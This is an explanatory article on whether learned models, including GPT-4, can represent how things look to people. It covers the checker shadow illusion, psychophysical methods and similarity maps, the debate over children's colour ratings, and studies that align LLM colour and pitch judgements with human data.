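# Can learned models represent what human perception is like, and not only give correct answers?

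## What separates a correct answer from a model of how something looks?

Experiential content is how things look, sound, feel, smell or taste to a person, as distinct from how they physically are. Psychologists have studied it since the nineteenth century by asking people to compare, match and rate what they perceive. A newer question is whether machines can represent it. These machines are mostly learned models, which are systems, usually neural networks, that get their behaviour from training on data. A learned model can label a photograph or transcribe a recording correctly without carrying any information about how the photograph looks or the recording sounds to a person.

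### The checker shadow

The checker shadow, a picture by the vision scientist Adelson (1995), is a standard example of the gap. A green cylinder stands on a board of light and dark grey squares and casts a soft shadow across it. Square A is a dark square in full light, and square B is a light square in the shadow. A looks dark grey and B looks light grey, but they have the same luminance, the amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface. According to *More Evidence*, a page from Adelson's Perceptual Science Group at MIT, the eyedropper tool in an image editor gives RGB values of 120-120-120 for both. The page also suggests looking at the squares through two holes in a piece of cardboard, which hides the rest of the board and makes the illusion go away.

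The luminance of a surface (L) is the light that falls on it (the illumination, I) multiplied by the share of that light it reflects (the reflectance, R), so L = I × R. Suppose 100 units of light fall on square A, whose dark paint reflects 20% of them, and 40 units fall on square B, whose lighter paint reflects 50%. Both squares then send 20 units to the eye. The eye receives only the product, and Blakeslee and McCourt (2015) point out in *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms* that countless pairs of I and R would give the same product. The luminance of a single patch is therefore not enough to work out how much light its paint reflects.

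Human vision gets around this with clues from the rest of the picture, and Perceptual Science Group @ MIT's *Explanation* gives several. Square B is lighter than its neighbours, so it is probably a light square even though it is in shadow. Shadows often have soft edges and paint often has sharp ones, so vision tends to discount gradual changes of light. The edges form an X where four squares meet, which usually means that they come from paint. As a result, B looks much like the light squares outside the shadow, as *A Unified Account of Perceptual Layering and Surface Appearance* describes. *Explanation* describes this as a success because the visual system, though poor at measuring light, has the more useful job of working out what the objects in view are like.

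The stimulus is the physical thing presented to a person, here an image with given pixel values. The appearance is how the stimulus seems to that person. Squares A and B are the same grey as stimuli but differ in appearance.

A system could be asked three questions about the two squares: whether they are physically the same, which one looks lighter, and which grey, on a plain background, would look like each of them. A light meter's readings answer only the first. Anyone who took them as answers to the other two would conclude that the squares look alike and that one grey matches both. Most people can answer the questions about appearance but get the physical one wrong until they try the cardboard. B still looks lighter to them afterwards, so they can say without contradiction that the pixels are the same and that B looks lighter.

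The question about matching greys is harder to pass by luck than the question about which square looks lighter. "B" is one of only two or three possible answers to the second question, and the picture is famous, so a system could guess the answer or repeat it from a textbook. A match is a quantity that should change when someone weakens the shadow or repaints the neighbouring squares. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024), a toolbox of psychological experiments for neural networks, turns this into a procedure. A researcher adds a small read-out to a trained network and uses simple greyscale shapes to teach the read-out to estimate the grey wherever a small white arrow points. The researcher then shows the network the checker shadow and points the arrow at A and B in turn. If the network processes the scene as human vision does, the read-out should give a lighter value for B than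 for A.

"Looks lighter" can mean two things. Blakeslee and McCourt distinguish brightness, how much light seems to come from a patch, from lightness, the shade the surface itself seems to have. They had four observers match patches in a set of well-known displays, including one derived from the checker shadow. The brightness and lightness matches agreed under even lighting but differed when a patch lay in a shadow or under a transparent layer. So the grey that a person picks for square B depends on which of the two the experimenter asked for. *The cost of aiming for the best answers* similarly treats "equally dark" as an answer about the checker shadow's pixels and "A is darker than B" as an answer about its paint.

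Blakeslee and McCourt go further and argue that a lightness match in a shadow is an inference about how the patch would look if the shadow were gone. This is contentious, since a rival camp holds that vision evolved to deliver surface lightness. But if Blakeslee and McCourt are right, some of what people say about B is a judgement based on its appearance rather than a report of it, and a model fitted to such answers will have learned a mixture of the two.

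A single matching grey on a plain background also can't reproduce the lighting, which is part of how the scene looks. *A cortical edge-integration model of object-based lightness computation* describes A as looking like a dark surface in bright light and B as looking like a light surface in shadow.

### Four claims about a model

People who say that a model "sees" the checker shadow as humans do could mean any of several things. It helps to set them out in order of strength:

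1. The model gives the physically correct answer: A and B have the same pixel values.
2. The model gives the answer that people give about appearance: B looks lighter, and a person would match it to a certain lighter grey.
3. The model's internal states are organised as human appearances are: its state for B is closer to its state for the light squares in full sun than to its state for A.
4. The model has experiences itself: B looks some way to it.

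The claims are only loosely ordered, because a later one can be true when an earlier one is false. A model could get the appearance right and the pixels wrong, as most people do. A bat presumably has experiences, but nobody expects its internal states to correspond to how things look to humans. The question of whether learned models can represent what human perception is like concerns claims 2 and 3. Claim 1 is about physics, and claim 4 is about the model's own inner life, if it has one.

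The word "correct" causes much confusion, because whoever writes a test's answer key decides whether "the same" or "B" earns the mark. Answer matching means giving the response that the key scores as correct, whatever produced it. It is especially hard to tell what produced the answer of a vision-language model (VLM), a learned model that takes images and text and answers in text, because its training text may well include captions that explain the illusion. Early VLMs sometimes gave the answer people give to an illusion and sometimes the physically accurate one, as Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* reported, but neither answer alone shows how the model arrived at it.

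Claim 2 is about outputs, while claim 3 is about internal representations, meaning patterns of activity inside a model or a brain that carry information the system can use. Good outputs are weak evidence about these patterns. Biscione and colleagues describe a network that recognises objects by their texture. It could still predict activity quite well in a brain that recognises objects by shape, because texture and shape go together in ordinary photographs, where things shaped like cats also have fur. They also cite a finding that some well-known predictions of activity in the visual areas V4 and IT depended more on the backgrounds of scenes than on the objects. They propose using experimental psychologists' method of changing one thing at a time, such as putting the wrong texture on a shape, to see whether the model and the person still agree.

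A recent colour model offers substantial support for claim 2 but leaves claim 3 open. People are good at recognising the colour of a surface under changing light but surprisingly bad at judging the colour of the light itself. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which the brain first estimates the light and then subtracts it. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) describes a network that does not estimate the light first. It was trained on computer-rendered scenes in which the reflectance of every surface was known, and it learned which image features predict stable surface colours. According to the paper, the network reproduces human patterns of performance, while models that estimate the light do not.

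The human-like answers are interesting because the network was trained on a physical target and was never given human descriptions of how the scenes looked. One would expect this result if human vision also estimates surface properties. However, some knowledge of human vision did enter the training, because errors were penalised partly with CIEDE2000, a formula that scales colour differences to match the differences people perceive. The paper is also cautious about mechanism, saying only that the network's processing "may parallel" the human strategy. Similar answers are a reason to test whether it does, but they can't establish it.

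Some researchers would reject the premise of claim 3. In *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, the computational psychologist Barenholtz also uses the checker shadow as an example, but he rejects the usual view that the brain keeps internal states that stand for properties of the world, such as the reflectance of a surface. He argues that brains exist to produce useful behaviour, and that if the incoming signal holds enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain might as well use that information to act without reconstructing the world first.

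Barenholtz's argument is more about what the states are for than how they are arranged. Even if he is right that seeing B as light is a readiness to act on it as one acts on light things, a person's state for B would still be more like their states for the light squares outside the shadow than like their state for A. One can still ask whether a model's states show the same pattern. His objection does apply to read-outs. A researcher who trains a decoder to extract the lightness of square B from a network has shown that the information is there, but not that the network uses it.

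### Modelling an experience and having one

A model can represent a property without having it. A weather model represents a storm's pressure, wind and rainfall, but there is no wind or rain in the computer that runs it. Similarly, a model could predict exactly which grey a person would choose for square B, using internal states arranged just as that person's appearances are, but it would not follow that B looks like anything to the model. Claims 2 and 3 could therefore be true of a model even if claim 4 is false.

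The comparison with a storm shows that modelling something doesn't entail having it, but it doesn't show that a model of experience never has any. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding two and two really does add two and two, because anything that goes through the right steps is adding. Some philosophers think experience is like addition in this respect, so any system that runs the right process has experience, whatever it is made of. Others think experience is like storms or digestion, which no program produces, however accurately it simulates them.

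Whether a system must have an experience to model it fully is still an open question, and the answer affects what learned models can represent. Meteorologists can model a storm without standing in it, because numbers can capture everything they want to know about it. The same may be true of appearances, in which case a model that contained every match, confusion and judgement of similarity a person would make might leave nothing out. Or it might still lack what red looks like, if one can learn that only by seeing red. This disputed remainder is usually called "what it is like", a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in a 1974 paper about bats.

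A model can capture or miss many facts about how things look to people, regardless of who is right in that dispute. These include the fact that B looks lighter than A, roughly how much lighter it looks, and what would weaken the effect.

### Where the difference matters

A company designing a car dashboard can't tell from pixel values and screen measurements alone whether drivers will be able to read it, because legibility also depends on the glare, the surrounding panels and the driver's eyes. If a shadow always falls across one of two panels, the designer may have to give them different physical values to make them look equally light. Similarly, two sounds with the same decibel level can differ in how harsh they are to listen to, and whether an alarm will be painful also depends on its pitch, how long it lasts and who is listening.

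In cases like these, no one has yet rated the dashboard or reacted to the alarm, so a model that only reproduces familiar answers has none to draw on. A model of appearance could still predict how people would perceive the design before anyone builds it.

Users do not always want a model to perceive things as humans do. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that alignment with humans "could be good or bad" for a model. A program that reads medical scans should ideally be free of human visual errors. Blake Richards of McGill University sees a case for human-like errors in self-driving cars, since a car that makes human mistakes is easier for other road users to predict. A program meant to warn a radiologist about a spot she is likely to overlook would need to determine both what is on the scan and how it looks to her.

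## How is the content of a human experience measured?

Experimenters can't observe how square B looks to someone else, but they can ask that person to compare it with other things. The main methods of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, rely on such comparisons. A participant might make two things look the same, say whether they look different, rate how similar they look, or pick the odd one out of three.

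### Matching and telling apart

The search for a grey that looks like square B is an example of matching. The participant turns a dial that lightens or darkens a test patch on a plain background until the patch and the target look alike. People tend to stop a little early, so the experimenter starts the dial too light on some trials and too dark on others, and averages the settings. If square B has 20 units of light and the average setting is 34, the experimenter has measured the size of the illusion in physical units without asking the participant for words or numbers.

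In *Reply to Lev-Ari*, Afraz and Hasantash (2021) defend simple colour matching as their operational definition of colour perception, meaning the procedure that fixes what the term refers to in their experiment. A match shows that two things look alike to someone, but not how either of them looks. A person who saw red things the way others see green things, and vice versa, would still make the same matches.

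Discrimination experiments measure the smallest difference a person can notice. The experimenter hands the participant two weights, shrinks the difference between them from trial to trial, and finds the point where the participant picks the heavier one 75% of the time, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 will usually need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. According to Weber's law, the just noticeable difference (ΔI) is a roughly constant fraction (k) of the starting value (I), so ΔI / I = k. In this example, k is 0.02.

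*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) dates attempts to represent experience mathematically to at least 1860. That year, Gustav Fechner published a way to turn thresholds into a scale of sensation by counting each just noticeable difference as one step. If k is 0.02, each step adds 2% to the weight. It then takes about 35 steps to get from 100 grams to 200, because 1.02 multiplied by itself 35 times is almost exactly 2, and another 35 to get from 200 to 400. Sensation (S) therefore grows with the logarithm of the stimulus (I): S = c × log(I / I₀), where I₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can detect and c sets the units.

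Fechner had to assume that every step feels equally large. The experiment can't test this, since participants only said which weight was heavier. For the same reason, a model that reproduced every human threshold could still be wrong about which of two large differences looks larger to people.

### Rating pairs and choosing the odd one out

Similarity ratings measure large differences directly. In one task in *Context Binding in Visual Working Memory Is Reflected in Bilateral Event-Related Potentials*, participants saw two colour patches at once and rated their similarity from 1 (least similar) to 7 (most similar). The two colours came from a circle of 360 hues and could be identical, opposite each other, or at one of a dozen separations in between.

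Researchers often collect a similarity rating for every possible pair of stimuli. In *Predicting patient‐reported quality of vision through multifocal optics*, participants rated pairs of images showing how a point of light spreads when an optical system blurs it. One set of 15 hand-drawn images gave 105 pairs of different images and 15 pairs of identical ones. The identical pairs are a useful check because a participant who often gives them low ratings is probably not paying attention or has misunderstood the scale.

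Similarity ratings are limited by their scale. Two people may perceive the same degree of similarity but rate it 5 and 7, and a person who has already given one pair the lowest rating cannot give a lower one to a pair that looks even less similar.

In the odd-one-out task, participants choose an item instead of giving a number. For example, a participant sees red, orange and blue and picks the color that differs most from the others. Someone who picks blue has in effect judged red and orange to be the most similar pair. Komarova and Jameson (2013), in *A Quantitative Theory of Human Color Choices*, collected such choices from 52 observers.

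The third colour also fixes the context of the judgement, which a rating leaves vague. But comparing colours in threes requires more trials. Nine colours make 36 pairs but 84 sets of three, and 93 colours make 4,278 pairs but 129,766 sets of three. Even rating pairs takes many trials with 93 colours. The neuroscientist Tsuchiya (2025) reports that he and his colleagues ran more than 300,000 trials online to extend a table of similarity ratings from 9 colours to 93.

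### From a table of ratings to a map

A domain's similarity structure is the full set of judged similarities between its items. A table of 4,278 numbers is hard to read, so researchers usually turn it into a picture with multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places each item as a point so that the distances between points match the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible.

Suppose participants have rated all pairs of four colours, and the experimenter has averaged the ratings and converted them into dissimilarities, so that 0 means "looks identical" and larger numbers mean "looks less alike":

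| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| **Yellow** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| **Green** | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest map would be a line. If red is at 0 and yellow is at 1, green must be at 0 or 2, because it has to be 1 away from yellow. Its distance from red is then 0 or 2, but the distance in the table is 1.41. No arrangement on a line gets all six distances right. One of the best compromises puts red at 0, yellow at 0.50, green at 1.21 and blue at 1.71. This places red and blue farthest apart, although the participants judged them as alike as any pair in the table.

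A second dimension solves the problem, because the four colours fit on the corners of a square. If red is at (0, 0), yellow at (1, 0), green at (1, 1) and blue at (0, 1), each colour is 1 away from its two neighbours, and by Pythagoras' theorem the opposite corners are √(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41 apart.

Real ratings never fit a map perfectly, so a computer starts with a rough arrangement of points and measures the mismatch between the distances on the map and those in the table. It then moves the points a little to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until the mismatch stops shrinking. The researcher runs this procedure in one, two, three or more dimensions and usually chooses the number beyond which another dimension hardly improves the fit. This takes some judgement, because an extra dimension never makes the best fit worse. The directions on the finished map mean nothing in themselves, because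 rotating or flipping the map doesn't change any of the distances.

If the experimenter adds orange, lime, turquoise and purple to a square with red, yellow, green and blue at its corners, the new colours fall between the corners and start to fill in a circle. This is the colour circle, which Newton described in 1704. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, point out that the wavelengths of light form a line. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet they look more like each other than either looks like green. The circle therefore depends on how the visual system processes wavelengths, and not on the wavelengths alone.

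A quality space is a map of this kind. Each point is an experience, and the farther apart two points are, the less similar the experiences. Researchers have also made these maps for other senses. Paßler and Doerig mention a helix for musical pitch, on which a note sits directly above the same note an octave lower, and a tetrahedron for taste.

The psychologist Hans Henning's smell prism, published in 1916, shows how much a map of perception can depend on its maker's assumptions. Its six corners were "primary" odours that he and two collaborators had identified by describing what they smelled on a walk through a botanical garden. He then had participants arrange unlabelled odours by similarity and found smooth transitions between the six. But he had assumed from the start that there were six primaries, and a critic complained in 1927 that he had no proper statistics to support them. Researchers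 still dispute how many dimensions a map of smell needs.

The researcher also chooses how to measure distance. In the colour square, the distance from red to green is 1.41 in a straight line but 2 along the sides, which is called the city-block distance. If straight-line distances fit people's ratings better, psychologists conclude that people perceive the dimensions as a blend, and if city-block distances fit better, that people perceive them separately. *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli* applied this test to colours in its final experiment. The experimenters also planned to compare the resulting map with the colours' codes in the Munsell system, a standard catalogue, and to use the map instead of the codes if the two disagreed.

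Paßler and Doerig insist that researchers build quality spaces from behaviour. In their view, nobody has mapped brain activity directly onto experience, only onto reports of it. They accept reports as a proxy because people's ratings should follow the structure of their experience under normal conditions. But a participant under pressure may give ratings that don't reflect how things look to her, and a patient who is conscious but completely paralysed can't give any.

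A good fit also doesn't establish that experience itself has the structure of the map. Kleiner and Ludwig examine the idea that a space belongs to experience if its points stand for qualities of experience and its distances satisfy the mathematical rules for distance. They object that this condition admits far too many spaces. Multiplying every distance in the colour square by any positive number gives a space that also satisfies the rules, and nothing about seeing colours singles out one of these infinitely many spaces.

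They propose a stricter condition. A structure belongs to experience only if, when one experience changes into another, some aspect of experience changes in exactly those cases where the structure is not preserved. One of their examples is relative similarity, as when two colours look alike beside a third. Under this condition, "red looks more like orange than like blue" would be a safer claim about experience than "red is 1.41 away from green".

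### Similarities that break the rules of distance

A distance must obey three rules. It is zero between a point and itself and positive between different points; it is the same in both directions; and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's judgements of similarity can break all three.

In his best-known example, which concerns direction, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. For the rule about detours, he pointed out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was similar to Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia were hardly similar.

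Tversky's explanation was that people compare lists of features. If A and B are the features of two items a and b, his formula for the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

The first term stands for the features that a and b share, the second for those that only a has, and the third for those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose that f counts features, and that North Korea and China share four, while North Korea has one that China lacks and China has six that North Korea lacks. People attend more to the item they are asked about, so let α be 0.8 and β be 0.2, with θ at 1. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 2, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 4.8 − 0.2 = −1.

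Judgements about countries depend more on knowledge than on appearance, but perceptual judgements seem to be asymmetric too. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* lists repeated findings of asymmetry in judgements about colours, faces and objects. It also says that researchers know of the problem but few check for it in their own data.

Of the two violations, asymmetry is the greater problem for a map. Suppose the dissimilarities are 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 2 for Cuba and Russia, and 9 for Jamaica and Russia. The detour through Cuba is 4, which is shorter than the direct route and so violates the triangle inequality. But ratings have no natural zero, so a researcher may add 5 to every dissimilarity between different items. The detour and the direct route are then both 14, which the triangle inequality allows. Asymmetry can't be fixed this way, because a map has only one distance between two points.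 Researchers normally average the two directions before they draw the map, which removes the asymmetry from the data.

A learned model can therefore match the averaged map well without capturing the asymmetry. Distances between the model's internal states are also symmetric, whatever the model does with those states later. One remedy is to keep the ratings for the two directions separate. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, describe experiences as objects joined by directed arrows. These arrows can carry similarity ratings, so the rating from red to pink can differ from the rating from pink to red.

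### The noise ceiling

People disagree about how similar things look, and the same person gives different answers when repeating the task, so no model can match every answer. The noise ceiling is the best agreement any model could reach with these answers.

Suppose ten people do two odd-one-out trials. With red, orange and blue, nine pick blue. With red, yellow and blue, six pick blue and the rest are split. A model that gives one answer per trial does best by answering "blue" both times, which agrees with 15 of the 20 human choices, or 75%. If a long experiment had the same 75% ceiling, a model that agreed with 72% of the choices would have done very well, because it would have gained 39 of the 42 percentage points available above the 33% expected from guessing.

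The calculation is different for ratings, where researchers usually measure agreement by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. Suppose a group rates the same pairs in two sessions and the two sets of averages correlate at 0.64. Both sessions contain noise, but a model that had the true underlying values would have none. If the errors in the two sessions are independent, that model would correlate with either session at √0.64 = 0.80, so the ceiling is 0.80 rather than 0.64.

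The ceiling also depends on whose answers the model has to match. In *Visuo-haptic processing of unfamiliar shapes*, children and adults rated the similarity of unfamiliar shapes. The children's ratings correlated with the adults' at 0.55 among those who looked at the shapes and 0.60 among those who felt them. A model that reproduced the adults' visual ratings exactly would therefore have scored only 0.55 against the children's. That figure is a rough estimate from these samples, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.72.

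A model that falls well short of the ceiling is missing something people have in common. Komarova and Jameson found this with CIELAB, a standard formula that calculates the difference between two colours from measurements of their light. It accounted for 81% of their observers' odd-one-out choices across all colours, 79% among reds and 66% among blues. Komarova and Jameson concluded that differences between observers, or between one observer's answers on different occasions, could not explain the rest. The observers must have shared some way of judging colours that the formula leaves out.

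Not all disagreement is noise, however. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* describes two hypothetical people, Wy and Zed, who agree that light of 500 nanometres is pure green, with no blue or yellow in it, but disagree about whether light of 490 or 510 nanometres is greener. Their eye pigments or past visual experience may differ. If each of them gives the same answer every time, the disagreement reflects a difference in how the light looks to them. A single model of the average person would have to get one of them wrong, but a separate model for each could get both right.

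### Do children's ratings show how colours look to them?

A 2025 dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) was about how to tell noise from a real difference. The psychologist Yusuke Moriguchi of Kyoto University and his colleagues, including Tsuchiya, had asked whether young children experience colours as adults do. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Nobody can compare them directly between two people, so the researchers compared "qualia structures", the relations among each person's own experiences. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* recommends this approach because it replaces an intractable question with a quantitative one about how similar two structures are. Some philosophers go further and hold that the relations determine what the experiences are like.

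In the experiment described in Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults rated the similarity of pairs drawn from nine colours. They used a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", on a touch panel or a computer, online or in person. The task needed hardly any language. Only about half of the three-year-olds tested finished the touch-panel version with reliable answers, although another Kyoto University release (2025, in Japanese) says that even three-year-olds can do the task easily. The results for the youngest group therefore come from the children who could manage it.

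Moriguchi and colleagues found that the structure of the ratings was much the same in both countries and from age three to adulthood. This surprised them because children's use of colour names changes a great deal over those years. Ratings of some pairs, such as red and blue, differed slightly with age, and the researchers took these differences as signs of subtle changes in the experience of colour.

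Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?*, replied that the small differences could be noise. They tested this by simulating children who perceived colours as adults do but answered less reliably. For each simulated child, they took the ratings of a randomly chosen adult from the study and replaced a share of them with random ones, from 20% for a three-year-old down to 5% for a twelve-year-old. They also added further random variation, which was larger for younger ages. The simulated children showed the same differences with age as the real ones.

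Random errors can push an average in one direction when the true rating is at the end of the scale. Suppose every adult gives red and blue the lowest similarity rating, 1. A child who sees them in the same way but answers at random 20% of the time will average 2.5 on the random answers, so her average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. An older child who answers at random 5% of the time will average about 1.08. On a graph, red and blue would seem to grow less alike as children get older, even though the way they look has not changed.

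The simulation is strong evidence against reading the age differences as changes in experience. It is weaker evidence that noise caused them, because Bosten and Franklin chose the amounts of noise themselves. An experimenter could check this by having each child rate the same pairs several times and measuring how much the answers vary.

Their argument weakens the main finding much less. The simulated children started out as adults, so the simulation should reproduce the real children's data if children's colour structure is like that of adults. The reply to the letter by Moriguchi and colleagues restates that finding in its title, *Children's color qualia structure is similar to adults'*. Noise could still hide a real difference in the youngest children, which limits how much they can claim.

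Young children's colour ratings could also be erratic because comparing colours is hard for them, whatever the colours look like to them. In *Developmental study of similarity judgments involving dimensions* (1977), children in kindergarten and third grade judged the similarity of colours, sizes and shapes. Scaling gave a good fit more often for the older children, and the age groups differed mostly on colour. The paper's interpretation is that children learn to relate colours to one another later than they learn to relate sizes or shapes.

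Bosten and Franklin also objected that it is unclear what such ratings can reveal about qualia at all. Researchers had applied multidimensional scaling to colour ratings, including children's, for decades, and had described this as studying colour appearance or representation. Bosten and Franklin argue that Moriguchi and colleagues used the same method and only changed the name of what it measures. The visual system carries information about colour at many stages, from the light-sensitive cones in the eye to widespread areas of the cortex, and a change at any stage could alter the ratings. Models of the earliest signals already account well for the maps that scaling produces.

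A defender of the method can reply that those early signals should predict judgements about the experience because they help to cause it. That seems right, but we still can't tell which stage a set of ratings reflects. The Institute of Art and Ideas article *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* adds that language models can match the colour similarities of people with normal colour vision without necessarily experiencing colour.

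The objection matters for learned models even if one sets qualia aside. If simple models of signals from the eye can produce most of the colour circle, a network that also produces it may have learned little more than those signals. Harder tests would use judgements that the simple models get wrong, such as the choices among blues that CIELAB failed to predict.

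## How much of the structure of perception can a model learn from words alone?

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it has learned only from text, it gets no signals from an eye, an ear or a tongue. If its answers still reproduce the colour circle, it must have learned the circle from text written mostly by people who could see.

### Asking GPT to rate colours, tones and tastes

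*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the kind of similarity experiment that psychologists run on people. Each prompt described the task and the rating scale, gave three pairs of stimuli with the ratings people had given them, and ended with a new pair whose rating was left blank. The researchers collected ten ratings of every pair from each model, averaged them, and correlated the averages with human data.

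The prompts had to describe the stimuli in text, so they gave colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used in web design (#FF0000 is pure red). The correlations below come from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, depending on the domain.

| Domain | Stimuli | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
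| Consonants | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

The correlations are highest for stimuli that a few numbers can specify. Anyone who knows what a decibel is can work out, without hearing anything, that 71 decibels is closer to 72 than to 74. No such number distinguishes an oboe from a French horn, so a model has to rely on what people have written about the two sounds.

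Comparing numbers can't fully explain the models' similarity ratings for tones, because the ratings jumped up again at exactly 12 semitones, an octave, as they do for Western listeners. If the models had only compared frequencies, the ratings would have fallen steadily as the tones moved apart. When Marjieh and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to GPT-3's ratings, after some smoothing, they got the helix that psychologists use to represent pitch. GPT-4's colour ratings gave the colour circle, and its consonant ratings grouped the sounds by where in the mouth a speaker makes them.

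Introductions to music theory also cover the octave. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios. A model that had learned the rule "notes an octave apart sound alike" could apply it to any pair of tones and give human-like answers without having an internal arrangement of tones like a listener's. Memorization is a less likely explanation, at least for pitch and consonants, because the researchers had only just collected those ratings themselves.

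They also compared the models with the agreement between two halves of their participants, which was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, and concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with people. This is a little generous, because by the square-root rule for noise ceilings, a model that had the true values would reach at least 0.95 for pitch and 0.68 for consonants. GPT-4 was close to the ceiling for pitch but had room to improve on consonants.

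A second experiment tested whether the language of the prompt affects how GPT-4 names colours. GPT-4 and human volunteers chose names for 330 colours from a list of 15, in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 made the same distinction when prompted in Russian, but it put the boundary in a different place. Its main choice was *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, while for Russian speakers the counts were 29 and 26. In English it overused "turquoise", which was its main choice for 46 colours but the volunteers' main choice for only 15. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the difference in naming must come from the language.

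### What a hex code gives away

A hex code specifies the amounts of red, green and blue light in a stimulus, with two characters for each, but doesn't describe how the colour looks. A model could turn two codes into numbers, calculate the distance between them and report that as a rating. "Words alone" is therefore a loose description of these experiments, since the text includes measurements.

Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) explain in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations* how a model could learn what hex color codes represent. Web pages contain hex codes in the instructions for drawing their images, along with sentences about what the images show. Text from the web therefore links particular shades to particular things, even shades that have no common name.

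One study asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated each of 71 colours with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". Arithmetic on a colour's hex code can't produce these associations, because nothing in the digits connects a colour to a lion. For each concept, the study correlated GPT-4's ratings with those of people who had seen the colours as patches on a screen. The correlations averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. Ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at 0.93 on average, so GPT-4 had learned a good deal about these associations but still fell well short of people.

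### Matching two tables without labels

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates a model's table of similarities with a human one. The researcher matches the model's rating of each pair, such as red and blue, with the human rating of the same pair, then calculates one correlation across all the pairs. Many researchers use the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, so a model gets a perfect score if it puts the pairs in the same order as people do, from most to least alike.

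RSA assumes that red in one table corresponds to red in the other. Unsupervised alignment drops this assumption and uses the distances to estimate which items correspond.

Suppose in a human table red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue are 2 apart, and red and blue are 2.5 apart. In a second table, without labels, X and Y are 2.5 apart, Y and Z are 1 apart, and X and Z are 2 apart. Only orange has distances of 1 and 2 to the other colours, and only Z has those distances in the second table, so Z must be orange. In the same way, Y must be red and X must be blue. If we matched Y to orange and Z to red instead, two of the three distances would be wrong by 0.5, and the squared errors would add up to 0.5 instead of 0.

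If all three colours were the same distance apart, this would not work. There are six ways to match three items with three others, and all six would fit perfectly. A colour circle with eight evenly spaced colours would have the same problem, because one could turn it or flip it into 16 positions that look the same. Alignment without labels can only succeed if the structure is lopsided, so that each item has its own pattern of distances. (Whether a lopsided structure also rules out an inverted spectrum, in which one person's red is another's green, is a further question.)

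For 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible matches, far too many to check. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the smallest value of

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in the first table, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l in the second. Γ is a table of weights, and Γᵢₖ says how strongly the current solution matches colour i to colour k. The term for two pairs is large when their distances differ and the solution matches them anyway. The procedure goes as follows:

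1. Scale both tables so that their values run from 0 to 1.
2. Fill Γ with random weights.
3. Adjust the weights to make the sum smaller, until no small adjustment helps.
4. Start again from other random weights, and keep the Γ with the smallest sum.
5. Bring the labels back, and count the colours whose largest weight goes to the same colour in the other table. Their share is the matching rate.

The restarts are necessary because the search can get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times for each comparison. During the search, they also added a term that favours spreading the weights out, which makes the calculation more efficient, and varied the term's strength from run to run.

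### Ninety-three colours

The human data came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness, whom Kawakita and colleagues call colour-atypical. Participants rated pairs from a set of 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, given as hex codes. The baselines were two standard measures of colour difference, straight-line distance between RGB values and the CIEDE2000 formula, which uses CIELAB colour coordinates.

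| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Spearman correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.71 | 4.30% |
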